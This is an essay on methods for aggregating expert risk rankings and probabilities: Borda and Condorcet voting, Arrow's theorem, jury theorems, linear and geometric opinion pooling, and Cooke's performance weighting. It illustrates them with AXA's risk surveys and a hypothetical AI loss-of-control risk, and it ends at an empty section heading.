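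The insurer AXA uses the same method for an annual survey of risks to society. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), the polling company Ipsos showed 3,595 "experts" in 57 countries a list of 25 risks and asked them to pick and rank five by potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first place earned five points, a second place four, and so on down to one. According to Ipsos' *Future Risks Survey 2025* (2025), the calculation has been the same since 2018.

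The respondents were experts only in a loose sense. AXA employed 82% of them and included all staff, whether or not they had expertise in a particular risk. AXA describes them as working mainly in risk management, but Ipsos' breakdown shows that only 15% of the AXA employees worked in that field, slightly more than the 12% in distribution and marketing.

The 2025 results illustrate the broad support that Borda's defenders value. Climate change topped the overall list and ranked in the top three in every region. European respondents, almost half of the total, put geopolitical instability first, but it came fourth in each of the other three regions.

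A divisive risk does better when experts rank only their top few risks than when they rank them all. If each member of the example panel ranks only three risks, for 3, 2 and 1 points, A gets 27, B 17, X 9, C 7 and D none. X moves up to third because the seven can no longer give C extra points for being further above X. If everyone agrees on the order of the other risks and each expert ranks t risks, X needs more than t/(t + 1) of the panel to come first, by the earlier calculation. With AXA's five places, that would be more than 83% of the panel, however many risks there were to choose from. A full ranking of 25 risks would require more than 96%.

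Near-duplicate items can still lower a risk's score. AXA's 2025 list, for example, included "AI and big data", "smart and autonomous systems", "disruptive technologies" and "ethical risks regarding the use of technology". Suppose 100 respondents are worried mainly about AI. A single AI item would get 500 points from them. If there were two AI items, each ranked first by half of the respondents and second by the other half, each item would get 450. If respondents chose only their favourite of the two, each item would get 250.

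In 2026, AI and big data rose from fourth to first among the experts, ahead of climate change. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to the speed at which AI is changing economies and societies, and to uncertainty about its effects. That is surely a large part of the reason, but AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) also used a shorter list, with 20 risks instead of 25, and a larger group of 4,345 experts. If the shorter list had fewer overlapping technology items, some points that would have gone to those items may have gone to AI. A new item, "social fragmentation", entered the top ten in its first year, displacing another risk. The World Economic Forum is more cautious about changing its list of 33 global risks. For its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026), it renamed one risk and kept the underlying concepts broadly the same so that readers could compare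 years.

### Whether X deserves its low place

A defender of Borda scoring can accept this arithmetic and still say that X belongs in fourth place. Seven of the ten experts consider it the least likely catastrophe on the list. A risk near the top should have support across the panel, particularly if everyone is going to pay for the work on it. With five risks and ten experts, a risk that everybody ranks second gets 30 points, while one that seven rank first and three rank last gets 28. Saari also cites Emerson's experiments with divided groups, in which only the Borda count and close variants brought people together. This is a good argument for using Borda scoring to choose a joint programme of work.

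The score is less convincing as a measure of danger. All ten experts give A a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their agreement is a reason to trust that estimate, but it doesn't raise the risk above 2%.

Experts' agreement that a risk is serious is much more informative when they have each studied different evidence than when they have all just lived through the same event. The AXA survey gives some idea of how much a shared event can affect rankings. Its experts ranked pandemics tenth in 2018, eighth in 2019 and first in 2020. Over the next four years pandemics ranked third, fifth, ninth and ninth again, and in 2025 they dropped out of the top ten.

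The survey asks about the next five to ten years, and it is hard to believe that the danger rose and fell so steeply. Covid-19 was a good reason to take pandemics more seriously, and it still is five years later. The experts also didn't think the world had become well prepared. Among those Ipsos asked about pandemics, the share who considered public authorities well prepared fell from 33% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

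Part of the decline may be reasonable, because each respondent has only five places and may have needed them for war, inflation or AI. Pandemics also remained in the top ten outside Europe. But the United Nations found a similar decline in its *Global Risk Report* (2026), a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries. Biological risks and new pandemics fell more in perceived importance than any of the other 27 risks. The UN attributes this to a shift in attention.

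Agreement is better evidence of importance when experts regularly find out whether they were right. People who handle cyberattacks or insurance claims see new cases every week, so they can notice when they have exaggerated or ignored a threat. Nobody has had such feedback about an AI system escaping human control. The Delphi experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record, so a rule that favours broad support will tend to rank familiar risks higher, whether or not they are more dangerous.

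AI came first in the 2026 AXA survey despite lacking a long record as a risk, but it was listed as "AI and big data", which is a very broad item. People worried about privacy and people worried about extinction can both vote for it without taking each other's fears seriously. The respondents who chose it in 2025 most often cited threats to human rights and interests. Loss of control can therefore contribute to the top item on one list and come near the bottom of another that names it separately, even when the same experts rank both lists and their ranks are added up in the same way.

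## The case for majority comparison of pairs (Condorcet methods)

The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, preferred to compare two options at a time. For a risk panel, this means counting, for every pair of risks, how many experts rank each above the other, ignoring the other risks. A risk that a majority ranks above every other risk, compared one at a time, is the *Condorcet winner*. A *Condorcet method* is any rule that ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

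Borda's rule adds up these same votes, so a 10–0 win counts for more than a 6–4 win. A Condorcet winner has to beat every other option, but the size of each win doesn't matter.

On the example panel, X loses to each of A, B, C and D by seven votes to three. It comes last, one place lower than under Borda's rule, and A is the Condorcet winner. Because the panel contains only two different lists, the same seven experts form the majority on every pair the lists rank differently. Their list becomes the panel's list, and the other three experts' list has no effect on the result.

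The result reverses once the alarmed experts are in the majority. If there are six of them, X wins every comparison 6–4 and comes first, but Borda's rule still puts A first, with 34 points to X's 24.

| Experts alarmed about X | X's place by Borda score | X's place by pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tied 4th | 5th |
| 3 | 4th | 5th |
| 4 | Tied 3rd | 5th |
| 5 | 3rd | Ties with every rival |
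| 6 | Tied 2nd | 1st |
| 7 | 2nd | 1st |
| 8 | Tied 1st | 1st |
| 9 | 1st | 1st |

Both rules can rank a divisive risk too low, but under different conditions. Pairwise majority gives an alarmed minority no influence, since X does no better with four supporters than with none. Borda's rule gives a minority some influence, but can keep X from first place even when most of the panel is alarmed.

The majority threshold also stays at one half regardless of the list's length, whereas Borda's threshold rises as risks are added. Splitting D into seven narrower risks moved X out of first place under Borda's rule, but it has no effect here. With nine alarmed experts, X still beats A 9–1. Experts also gain less by ranking a rival last. In the earlier example, X still beats every other risk 7–3 after A's three supporters move X to the bottom of their lists.

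### When the majorities form a circle

Sometimes no risk beats all the others. Suppose three experts rank three risks as follows:

1. Cyberattacks, loss of control, power centralisation
2. Loss of control, power centralisation, cyberattacks
3. Power centralisation, cyberattacks, loss of control

Two of the three experts rank cyberattacks above loss of control, two rank loss of control above power centralisation, and two rank power centralisation above cyberattacks. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *cycle*. If the organisers compared two risks and then matched the winner against the third, whichever risk entered last would win, so the person who set the order would choose the top priority.

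Organisers therefore need a way to turn pairwise results into a complete ranking. The simplest is Copeland's rule. *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results* (Endriss, 2019) defines it as adding one point for every majority contest won and subtracting one for every one lost. On the example panel, A scores 4, B 2, C 0, D −2 and X −4.

Kemeny's rule takes more work. For each possible ranking of the risks, the organiser counts the disagreements, meaning every case in which an expert puts two risks in the opposite order, and then chooses the ranking with the fewest. In their lecture notes, Shah and Micha call this total the voters' unhappiness. On the example panel, the order A, B, C, D, X has 12 disagreements, because three experts rank X above each of the other four risks. The order X, A, B, C, D has 28.

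Neither rule can break the three-way cycle above, because the three experts' lists are symmetrical. Suppose instead that four experts submit the first list, three the second and two the third. The cycle remains, with majorities of 6–3, 7–2 and 5–4. Each risk wins one contest and loses one, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, the 5–4 for power centralisation over cyberattacks, and ranks cyberattacks first, loss of control second and power centralisation third. The drawback of Kemeny's rule is the number of possible rankings to consider, which is 120 for five risks and about 6 × 10^23 for 24.

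A panel can't produce a cycle if it has only two different lists, or if it has an odd number of members and their lists are all *single-peaked*. Lists are single-peaked when the risks can be arranged along one line, perhaps from the most familiar to the most speculative, so that each expert ranks risks lower the further they lie in either direction from the one they rank first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's rankings towards this pattern. A Delphi study might therefore produce fewer cycles than a single round of questions, even if it leaves the experts just as divided about which risk comes first.

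### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved that the trouble with cycles is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one, and wanted them to meet five conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an order, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every expert ranks one risk above another, the collective order does too.
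- No single expert's rankings prevail whatever the others think.
- The collective order of two risks depends only on how the experts rank those two.

If there are more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Comparison by majority fails the second, and Borda's rule fails the fifth (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always produce an order, but they also fail the fifth, because a third risk can affect how they rank the other two when there is a cycle.

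The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee for every possible combination of lists, and most of the problems arise from combinations that a given panel may never produce. The example panel, for instance, has no cycle. The theorem therefore does not show that an expert panel's collective judgement must be incoherent, though people sometimes read it that way. It also does not show that every rule is equally bad, since an organiser may have good reasons to care more about one condition than another.

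Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. That worry is reasonable for satisfaction, but experts' probabilities for X are all on the same scale, so an organiser who has them can use them.

Even verbal grades are enough to avoid the theorem. If experts grade each risk, say from "minor" to "extreme", an organiser with an odd number of experts can rank risks by their median grade and satisfy all five conditions, reworded for grades. But the experts must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards differ widely, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies. Avoiding the theorem may not raise X's rank, either. X's median probability on the example panel is 0.1%, so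 ranking by medians also puts it last.

### Why the majority might be right

Arrow treated rankings as preferences, and on that view a rule should find a fair compromise. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young contrasts this with the belief of the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory that people disagree because they misperceive the truth. If the risks have a true order, a good rule is one that is likely to find it, and the argument for majority voting is strongest in this case.

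The argument for comparing pairs by majority is Condorcet's *jury theorem*. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether X or A is more dangerous. If each expert has the same chance, above one half, of answering correctly, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one expert, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

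With 11 experts who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance of that is

sum from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from 11. So a panel of people who are only slightly better than a coin toss is right about three times in four. With 101 such experts, it would be right about 98% of the time. Nobody has to be brilliant, and nobody has to know the probability of anything. This is a powerful reason to overrule three alarmed experts, however sure of themselves they are.

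If each of the 11 experts is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority that is right about 25% of the time, and a larger panel does worse. The votes alone don't show whether the experts are this unreliable, because a more reliable panel could also split 7–4.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Experts who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they have read the same papers and learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) analyses cases where such shared influences sometimes mislead everybody. Suppose the evidence is helpful three times in four and misleading otherwise, and each expert is right 70% of the time when it is helpful but only 30% when it is misleading. Each expert's average is still 60%, but a panel of 11 is now right about 71% of the time, compared with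 75% if the experts were independent. Even an enormous panel never gets above 75%, because adding experts makes the panel more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

If the theorem requires independence only given the experts' shared evidence, the experts must also be right more often than not given that evidence, even when it is misleading. Dietrich (2008) concludes that no interpretation of probability justifies both of the theorem's conditions at the same time. How badly this affects a panel on AI depends on how similar the experts' errors are, but they are all likely to rely on much the same evidence because there is so little experience of loss of control to learn from.

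Even if both conditions hold, X may deserve a high rank. Suppose again that each expert is 60% accurate, and that before the vote X and A are equally likely to be the more dangerous. A 7–3 vote for A then gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^(7 − 3), or about 5 to 1, that the majority is right, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the three are right. If the three's estimate of 30% is correct in that case and the seven's estimate of 0.1% is correct otherwise, X has about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2% for A. A government should therefore worry more about X, even though the majority is probably right that X is less dangerous.

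### The most likely order

The jury theorem covers a single question with two answers, but a panel has to order a whole list. Condorcet extended his reasoning by assuming that each expert orders each pair of risks correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. He solved the problem for two and three options. Two centuries later, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 2013, first published in 1988) gave the general solution. Under this model, the order most likely to be true is the one Kemeny's rule selects.

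The proof is short. If the experts make N pairwise judgements in total and d of them disagree with some proposed order, then the probability of getting these judgements if that order is true is proportional to

p^(N − d) × (1 − p)^d.

Since p is bigger than 1 − p, this is largest when d is smallest, and Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest d.

On the example panel, the order with X last has 12 disagreements and the order with X first has 28. If p is 60%, the panel's answers are 1.5^16, or about 657, times as likely under the first order as under the second. Most of this apparently overwhelming evidence against X comes from counting each expert four times. An expert who gives X 0.1% has made one judgement about X, which places it below four rivals, but the model treats this as four independent findings. If each expert's view of X counted once, the ratio would be about 5, the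 same as in the vote between X and A.

The most likely order also need not begin with the risk that is most likely to be the worst. Young points out that Condorcet was wrong to assume it did, and that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best option more reliably. In the panel with six alarmed experts, X beats each of its four rivals 6–4, so Kemeny's rule puts it first. Borda's rule puts A first because A loses narrowly to X but beats B, C and D 10–0. If all 120 orders are equally likely to begin with and experts are right about a pair 55% of the time, the chance of being the worst risk is about 54% for A and 38% for X. If experts are right 65% of the time, it is 29% for A and 71% for X. The evidence can therefore support either rule's choice, depending on how accurate the experts are.

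*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) starts from voting rules already in use and tests whether some model of expert error would make each rule's result the best estimate of the truth. The model must have experts err independently and with the same probabilities. Such a model exists for Borda's rule and for any other rule that gives fixed points for each place. In the paper's model for Borda's rule with five risks, an expert is twice as likely to put the worst risk in any given place as in the place below it, so its chances of being ranked first to last are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

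Copeland's rule does not reliably find the order most likely to be correct under any model in which experts make independent errors. Two panels can each produce the order a, b, c, d, e under this rule, yet b can come first when the organisers merge the panels. A rule that always found the most likely order would not do this, because an order that best explains each panel's answers must also best explain the combined answers. Copeland's rule is easier to calculate than Kemeny's, but an organiser who wants the order most likely to be correct has less reason to use it.

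Neither Kemeny's model of error nor the one for Borda's rule fits the example panel, in which every expert ranks X either first or last. Under the Borda model, nobody would rank X in the middle three places in only about one in 400 panels of ten experts if X is the worst risk, and in even fewer if another risk is the worst. The most likely explanation for this pattern is that the experts are not all erring in the same way. They may have different evidence or assumptions, in which case neither model supports its rule.

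### What pairwise totals leave out

An organiser could notice such a split by reading the individual lists, but not from the pairwise totals alone. Ouaguenouni and colleagues proved this in 2026 with two example populations that rank three items, a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank the items a, b, c and the other half c, b, a.

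In both populations, every pair splits 50–50. Borda scores, Copeland scores and Kemeny's count of disagreements depend only on these totals, so all three rules give a complete tie for both populations. But in the first, a third of the people put a in each of the three places, much as if they had ranked the items at random. In the second, everyone puts b in the middle and a either first or last. A ministry would want to respond to the first case with more research into all three items, and to the second by finding out why there are two camps.

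Some measures of disagreement have the same limitation. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* that an earlier measure of polarisation can't distinguish a population split into two opposing halves from one with evenly scattered rankings.

If the organiser keeps only the totals, asking more pairwise questions or more people won't distinguish the two populations. Asking people to choose the most serious of three items will, because each item gets a third of the votes in the first population, while in the second a and c get half each and b gets none. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also show that three items are not always enough. For any number k, there are populations that give the same totals when people choose from sets of up to k items but different totals when they choose from sets of k + 1.

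Pairwise totals are sufficient if the organiser can safely assume something about how the rankings arise, such as that they are single-peaked along a known line or that they follow the Plackett–Luce model. In that model, every item has a fixed strength, and people fill each place in turn, choosing among the remaining items with probabilities proportional to their strengths. But the answer then depends on the assumption. If the totals are 50–50 for every pair, the Plackett–Luce model implies that all three items are equally strong and the rankings are scattered evenly. If the rankings are instead single-peaked along the line a, b, c, the same totals imply two opposing camps.

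## The case for averaging probabilities and ranking by expected harm

Suppose a minister can eliminate only one of the example panel's five risks, and each catastrophe would kill a million people. To work out how many lives each choice would save on average, she needs each catastrophe's expected harm, which here is its probability times its death toll. She can't get this from rankings or majority votes. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises organisations to set priorities by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

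The experts disagree about X, so the minister also has to decide how far to trust each group. Let c be her confidence that the alarmed experts are right, and suppose that otherwise the dismissive experts are. For her, the chance of X is then

c × 30% + (1 − c) × 0.1%.

This exceeds A's 2% whenever c is above about 6.4%. Even if she put the odds at 14 to 1 that the dismissive experts are right, she would still save more lives on average by working on X. If she trusts all ten experts equally, c is 30% and her probability for X is 9.07%, which gives 90,700 expected deaths, compared with 20,000 for A.

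### Three ways to pool ten probabilities

The 9.07% is simply the average of the ten answers. Statisticians call a weighted arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities a *linear pool*:

pooled probability = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn,

where the weights w add up to 1. Here every expert has a weight of one tenth, though an organiser could give better experts more. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the linear pool as the prevalent method for combining probability forecasts, and the Delphi study's chances of catastrophe are panel means too.

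The *median*, or middle answer, is 0.1% for X.

The *geometric pool* uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The organiser multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Odds of 30% are 3/7, and odds of 0.1% are 1/999, so for X the pooled odds are

((3/7)^3 × (1/999)^7)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0062,

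which is a probability of about 0.61%.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 9.07% | 0.61% | 0.1% |
| X's place | 1st | 4th | 5th |
| X's share of a budget divided by expected harm | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Alarmed experts needed to put X first | 1 | 5 | 6 |

With one alarmed expert, the mean for X is 3.09%, already above A's 2%. The geometric pool ranks X first only if at least five experts are alarmed, and with five it gives X just 2.03%. The median ranks X first only if a majority are alarmed, or if the panel splits five to five and the tie is resolved by convention. In that case the two middle answers are 0.1% and 30%, and X comes first only because the usual convention is to take their midpoint, 15%. The gap between the mean and median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers arose in the same way, from a minority of high answers.

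### What each pool preserves

Statisticians were already arguing about the choice of pool when Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the field. One way to make progress is to list properties that a pool should have and work out which pools have them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the main results. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only ones that meet two conditions:

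- If all the experts hold the same opinions, the pool adopts them.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give that event.

The second condition prevents whoever draws up the list of risks from changing the panel's probability for one risk by splitting another. Under Borda's rule, X lost first place on a panel with nine alarmed experts when D was split into seven narrower risks. The linear pool gives X the same probability whatever else is on the list.

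The geometric pool fails this condition. In the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen imagines three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric pool for each outcome is 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. The medians do worse, at 25% each, or 75% in total. Organisers can scale the pooled figures up to total 100%, but then an outcome's probability is 32.5% if they ask about it alone and 33.3% if they ask about all three. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, which also discusses this example, traces the discrepancy to how the organisers group the outcomes.

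In return, the geometric pool handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose all ten experts agree that a new test result is ten times as likely if X will happen as if it won't. Each expert multiplies their odds by ten, so 30% becomes 81% and 0.1% becomes 1%. Averaging these new probabilities gives 25%, but averaging the old ones first, to get 9.07%, and then multiplying the odds by ten gives 50%. The geometric pool gives 5.8% in either order.

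This property is called *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich and List warn that without it, someone could influence the panel's conclusion by choosing when to disclose evidence. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only the geometric pool has this property. Dietrich and List doubt that those conditions are compelling in themselves.

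A defender of averaging can answer that the discrepancy comes from keeping the weights fixed. The alarmed experts thought X more likely, so they also gave the test result a higher chance in advance and should get more weight once it is known. If the three experts' combined weight rises from 30% to 61%, as Bayes' rule requires when one group or the other is right, the weighted mean of the new answers is also 50%. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prefer the linear pool for a related reason. They find that, unlike other rules, it preserves a consensus about what the evidence supports.

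Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justified as a fair way to represent everyone's opinions, but not as a way to find the truth. To find the truth, they favour the geometric pool if the experts have all seen the same information, and multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them if each expert has separate information. Mennen gives an example with separate information. Two people start from a 50% chance, each finds independent evidence, and each arrives at 25%. Their combined evidence is stronger than either person's, so the right answer is 10%, lower than any average of the two.

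AI experts mostly read the same papers, and a Delphi study makes them share their reasons, so on this view an organiser should use the geometric pool and put X fourth. This is a serious objection to the mean, but it applies when the experts' answers are different interpretations of shared information, and the minister may think instead that one group is right about X and the other badly wrong. Mennen points out that if exactly one expert is reliable and nobody knows which, averaging the probabilities is exactly right. The example panel looks more like this second situation, because no answers fall between 0.1% and 30%. The number of experts in each group is still a poor guide to which group is right, but the minister needed only 6.4% confidence in the alarmed experts, and it would take a strong argument to lower her confidence below that.

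Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, say that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion, and Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, reached much the same view. For a minister choosing what to work on, the mean has one practical advantage over the other two. It gives her the same expected harm whether she averages the experts' probabilities and then multiplies by the death toll, or averages the experts' own estimates of expected harm.

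### Very low answers and zeros

Suppose the seven dismissive experts lower their answer from 0.1% to one in a billion. The linear pool falls only slightly, from 9.07% to 9.00%. The geometric pool falls from 0.61% to about one in 2.6 million.

Supporters of the geometric pool think the combined probability should fall when one expert gives an extremely low estimate. They argue that someone with good grounds for saying one in a billion must know a great deal, and that the mean discards this knowledge. A reader of Mennen's essay tested a version of this idea by simulating experts who watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different times. The experts who stopped latest knew the most and tended to give the most extreme answers, so averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as geometric pooling, worked better than averaging probabilities.

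Mennen replies that an extreme probability doesn't always come from strong evidence. One expert might give every possible sequence of 20 coin tosses a chance of about one in a million, while another gives a particular sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims inside knowledge. Similarly, an expert can give X a 0.1% chance just from the observation that new technologies rarely kill a million people, even if she has learned nothing about X in particular.

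Readers also objected that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, medians and geometric pools have consistently beaten means on yes-or-no questions. An organiser pooling forecasts of ordinary events should take this evidence seriously, but it is harder to apply to X. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). By this measure, 0.61% is a better forecast than 9.07% if risks like X happen less than about 4.8% of the time, and a worse one if they happen more often. Nobody has a collection of resolved risks like X from which to estimate that frequency.

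An answer of exactly zero causes a more basic problem. If nine experts give X 30% and the tenth gives it zero, the product of the odds is zero, and so is the geometric pool. One expert's answer overrides the other nine, whereas the mean would be 27%. Dietrich and List define the geometric pool only for experts who give every possibility some chance, partly because zeros from different experts could otherwise make the pooled probability of every possibility zero.

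An organiser can forbid zeros, but the pooled probability then depends heavily on what replaces them. If the tenth expert enters one in a million, the pooled probability is 10.5%. If the expert enters one in a hundred trillion, it is 1.8% and X falls below A, even though nobody can tell those two inputs apart by introspection.

### The dispute over a 1.6% risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry for an essay contest on the future of AI, has many of these problems. Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, much lower than most people in the field would have said. The essay breaks the route to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, then simulated thousands of forecasts by drawing an answer for each step at random and multiplying the six. The 1.6% is the geometric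 pool of these simulated forecasts, whose mean is 9.65%.

Critics thought the mean was the right summary. Bates had presented the simulated forecasts as a range of worlds we might live in, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6% if the 7.6% is correct.

I find no way round this arithmetic.

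Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Both sides can be right. If there is a 70% chance that the dismissive experts on the example panel are correct, the risk of X is probably negligible, but X still has a 9% chance of happening overall.

The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few sceptical answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates left out the lowest tenth. Bates also had to replace answers of 0%, and changed them to 1%, so a respondent who answered 0.1% counted as more sceptical than one who answered zero. If the seven dismissive experts on the example panel answered zero and the organiser changed this to 1%, the geometric pool for X would be 3.0%, and their answers of zero would have the odd effect of ranking X first.

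### Exaggeration and outliers

When most answers are low, the linear pool gives more influence to experts who exaggerate upwards than to those who exaggerate downwards. An alarmed expert who raises her answer from 30% to 100% lifts the mean for X from 9.07% to 16.07%, while a dismissive expert who cuts his from 0.1% to zero lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points. If nine experts gave X 0.1%, the tenth could move X to the top of the ranking with any answer above 19.1%, whether or not she believed it.

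Exaggerating downwards is just as easy under the geometric pool, where one dismissive expert on the original panel could move X from fourth to last by answering one in a billion. The median is much harder to manipulate, because an expert who is already above or below it can't move it by going further in the same direction.

In a large panel, one unreliable expert can move the mean probability only slightly. If 272 experts rated X and all but one said 0.1%, the remaining expert could not move X to the top of the ranking, whatever their answer. It would take 18 experts answering 30% to do that. Mennen counts this limit on one person's influence as an advantage of averaging probabilities rather than odds, since a probability can't exceed 100% but odds have no upper limit.

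On a small panel, the organiser can trim the answers by dropping the highest and lowest before taking the mean. If one answer is dropped at each end, a lone alarmed expert has no influence, and it takes two to put X first. The original panel's mean for X then falls only to 7.6%. But if the organiser drops three at each end, all three alarmed answers are lost and X comes last.

Trimming works well if the outlier is wrong. A reader of Mennen's essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked for the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine make a rough calculation from the sequence's length and answer one in 100 million.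 The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both.

An organiser can therefore ask for reasons. The virus expert could settle the matter by showing everyone the database, while the lottery player would have nothing to show. Asking for reasons takes more time than trimming and favours people who argue well. It also works best when others can check the reasons, which they often cannot do for claims about AI systems that nobody has built yet. If only the outliers have to explain themselves, some will move towards the middle to avoid the work.

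Another remedy is to pay experts by a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, under which they do best on average by stating what they really believe. An expert who believes the probability is 10% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.13 for reporting 30%. This encourages honesty about events that will soon happen or not, provided the reward is worth more to experts than what they could gain by exaggerating. It fails for catastrophes that would leave nobody to collect the payment, because the only scores that matter are then those for a world in which the catastrophe didn't happen, and the best answer in that world is zero.

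### Tiny chances of vast harm

Multiplying probability by severity can also let a very unlikely disaster dominate the ranking. Suppose a sixth risk, E, would prevent 10^16 future people from ever living, and the minister counts each of them as a death. E has more expected harm than X if its probability is above about one in 110 billion. Under the linear pool, one expert in ten could put E above X by answering one in ten billion, and nobody could tell whether she had thought carefully about that figure or made it up.

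The minister could limit how much any single outcome counts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) shows that such limits also matter for good outcomes. It models a benevolent planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the risk of human extinction. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of catastrophe. This result can reverse only if the value of greater wealth has no upper bound, because a rich enough future can then outweigh the risk of extinction. But any limit is a moral choice, and a low one would treat extinction as little worse than a disaster that kills a fraction of humanity.

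She could instead ignore every probability below a threshold such as one in a million. That would remove E, but she would also ignore a thousand separate dangers just below the threshold, even though the chance of at least one occurring is nearly one in a thousand. Someone could also hide a larger danger by splitting it into small enough pieces.

X's ranking doesn't depend on any of this. X ranks first because three experts give it a 30% probability, and its harm is no greater than that of the other four risks. People who object to acting on tiny probabilities may still reject the 30% estimate, but they need a different argument.

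### What the money would achieve

Expected harm measures how dangerous a risk is, but a minister who can't eliminate any of the risks also needs to know how much she can reduce each one. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) takes this approach to computer security. It uses a linear pool of staff estimates to judge how well an organisation's defences work, then ranks possible repairs by how much each would reduce the expected rate of successful attacks. On the example panel, X is over four times as dangerous as A. But if the same money could either halve A or cut X by a tenth, it should go to A, because halving A removes one percentage point of risk and cutting X removes 0.9.

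The minister might also pay for research into which group is right. Suppose again that she can eliminate one risk and gives the alarmed experts a 30% chance of being right. Without research, she eliminates X and prevents 90,700 deaths on average. If research could settle the question first, there is a 30% chance she would learn that X is the real danger and prevent 300,000 expected deaths by eliminating it. There is a 70% chance she would learn that it isn't and prevent 20,000 by eliminating A instead. She would then prevent 104,000 deaths on average, 13,300 more than without research. In practice, the research might take too long or settle nothing, and X could happen in the meantime.

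She couldn't have worked out the value of that research from the pooled figure alone. If all ten experts had said 9.07%, the linear pool would have been the same, but there would have been no disagreement for the research to settle.

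## The case for weighting experts by their accuracy (Cooke's method)

The linear pool put X at 9.07% by giving each of the ten experts a tenth of the weight. Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test whether they are. The organisers add *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon know, and score the experts on their responses. *Performance weighting* gives experts influence in proportion to those scores. Cooke's version is called the classical model because its scoring resembles a classical statistical test.

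Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, defend weighting experts by accuracy by describing a choice that organisers often face once the answers are in. One expert was very confident on the seed questions and badly wrong, while another gave precise answers that held up. It is difficult to justify giving the two an equal say on the question that nobody can check. The gap between experts is often wide. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, looked at 530 experts who had answered questions from their own fields. About three quarters did so poorly that a standard statistical test would reject their stated probabilities.

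The method also spares organisers from judging experts by reputation. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) reports that weighting experts by how often they are cited has been criticised for often excluding people from industry and for producing inaccurate results. Under Cooke's method, all experts start equal, and the panel agrees to the scoring rule before anyone knows who will get more weight.

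### Calculating the weights

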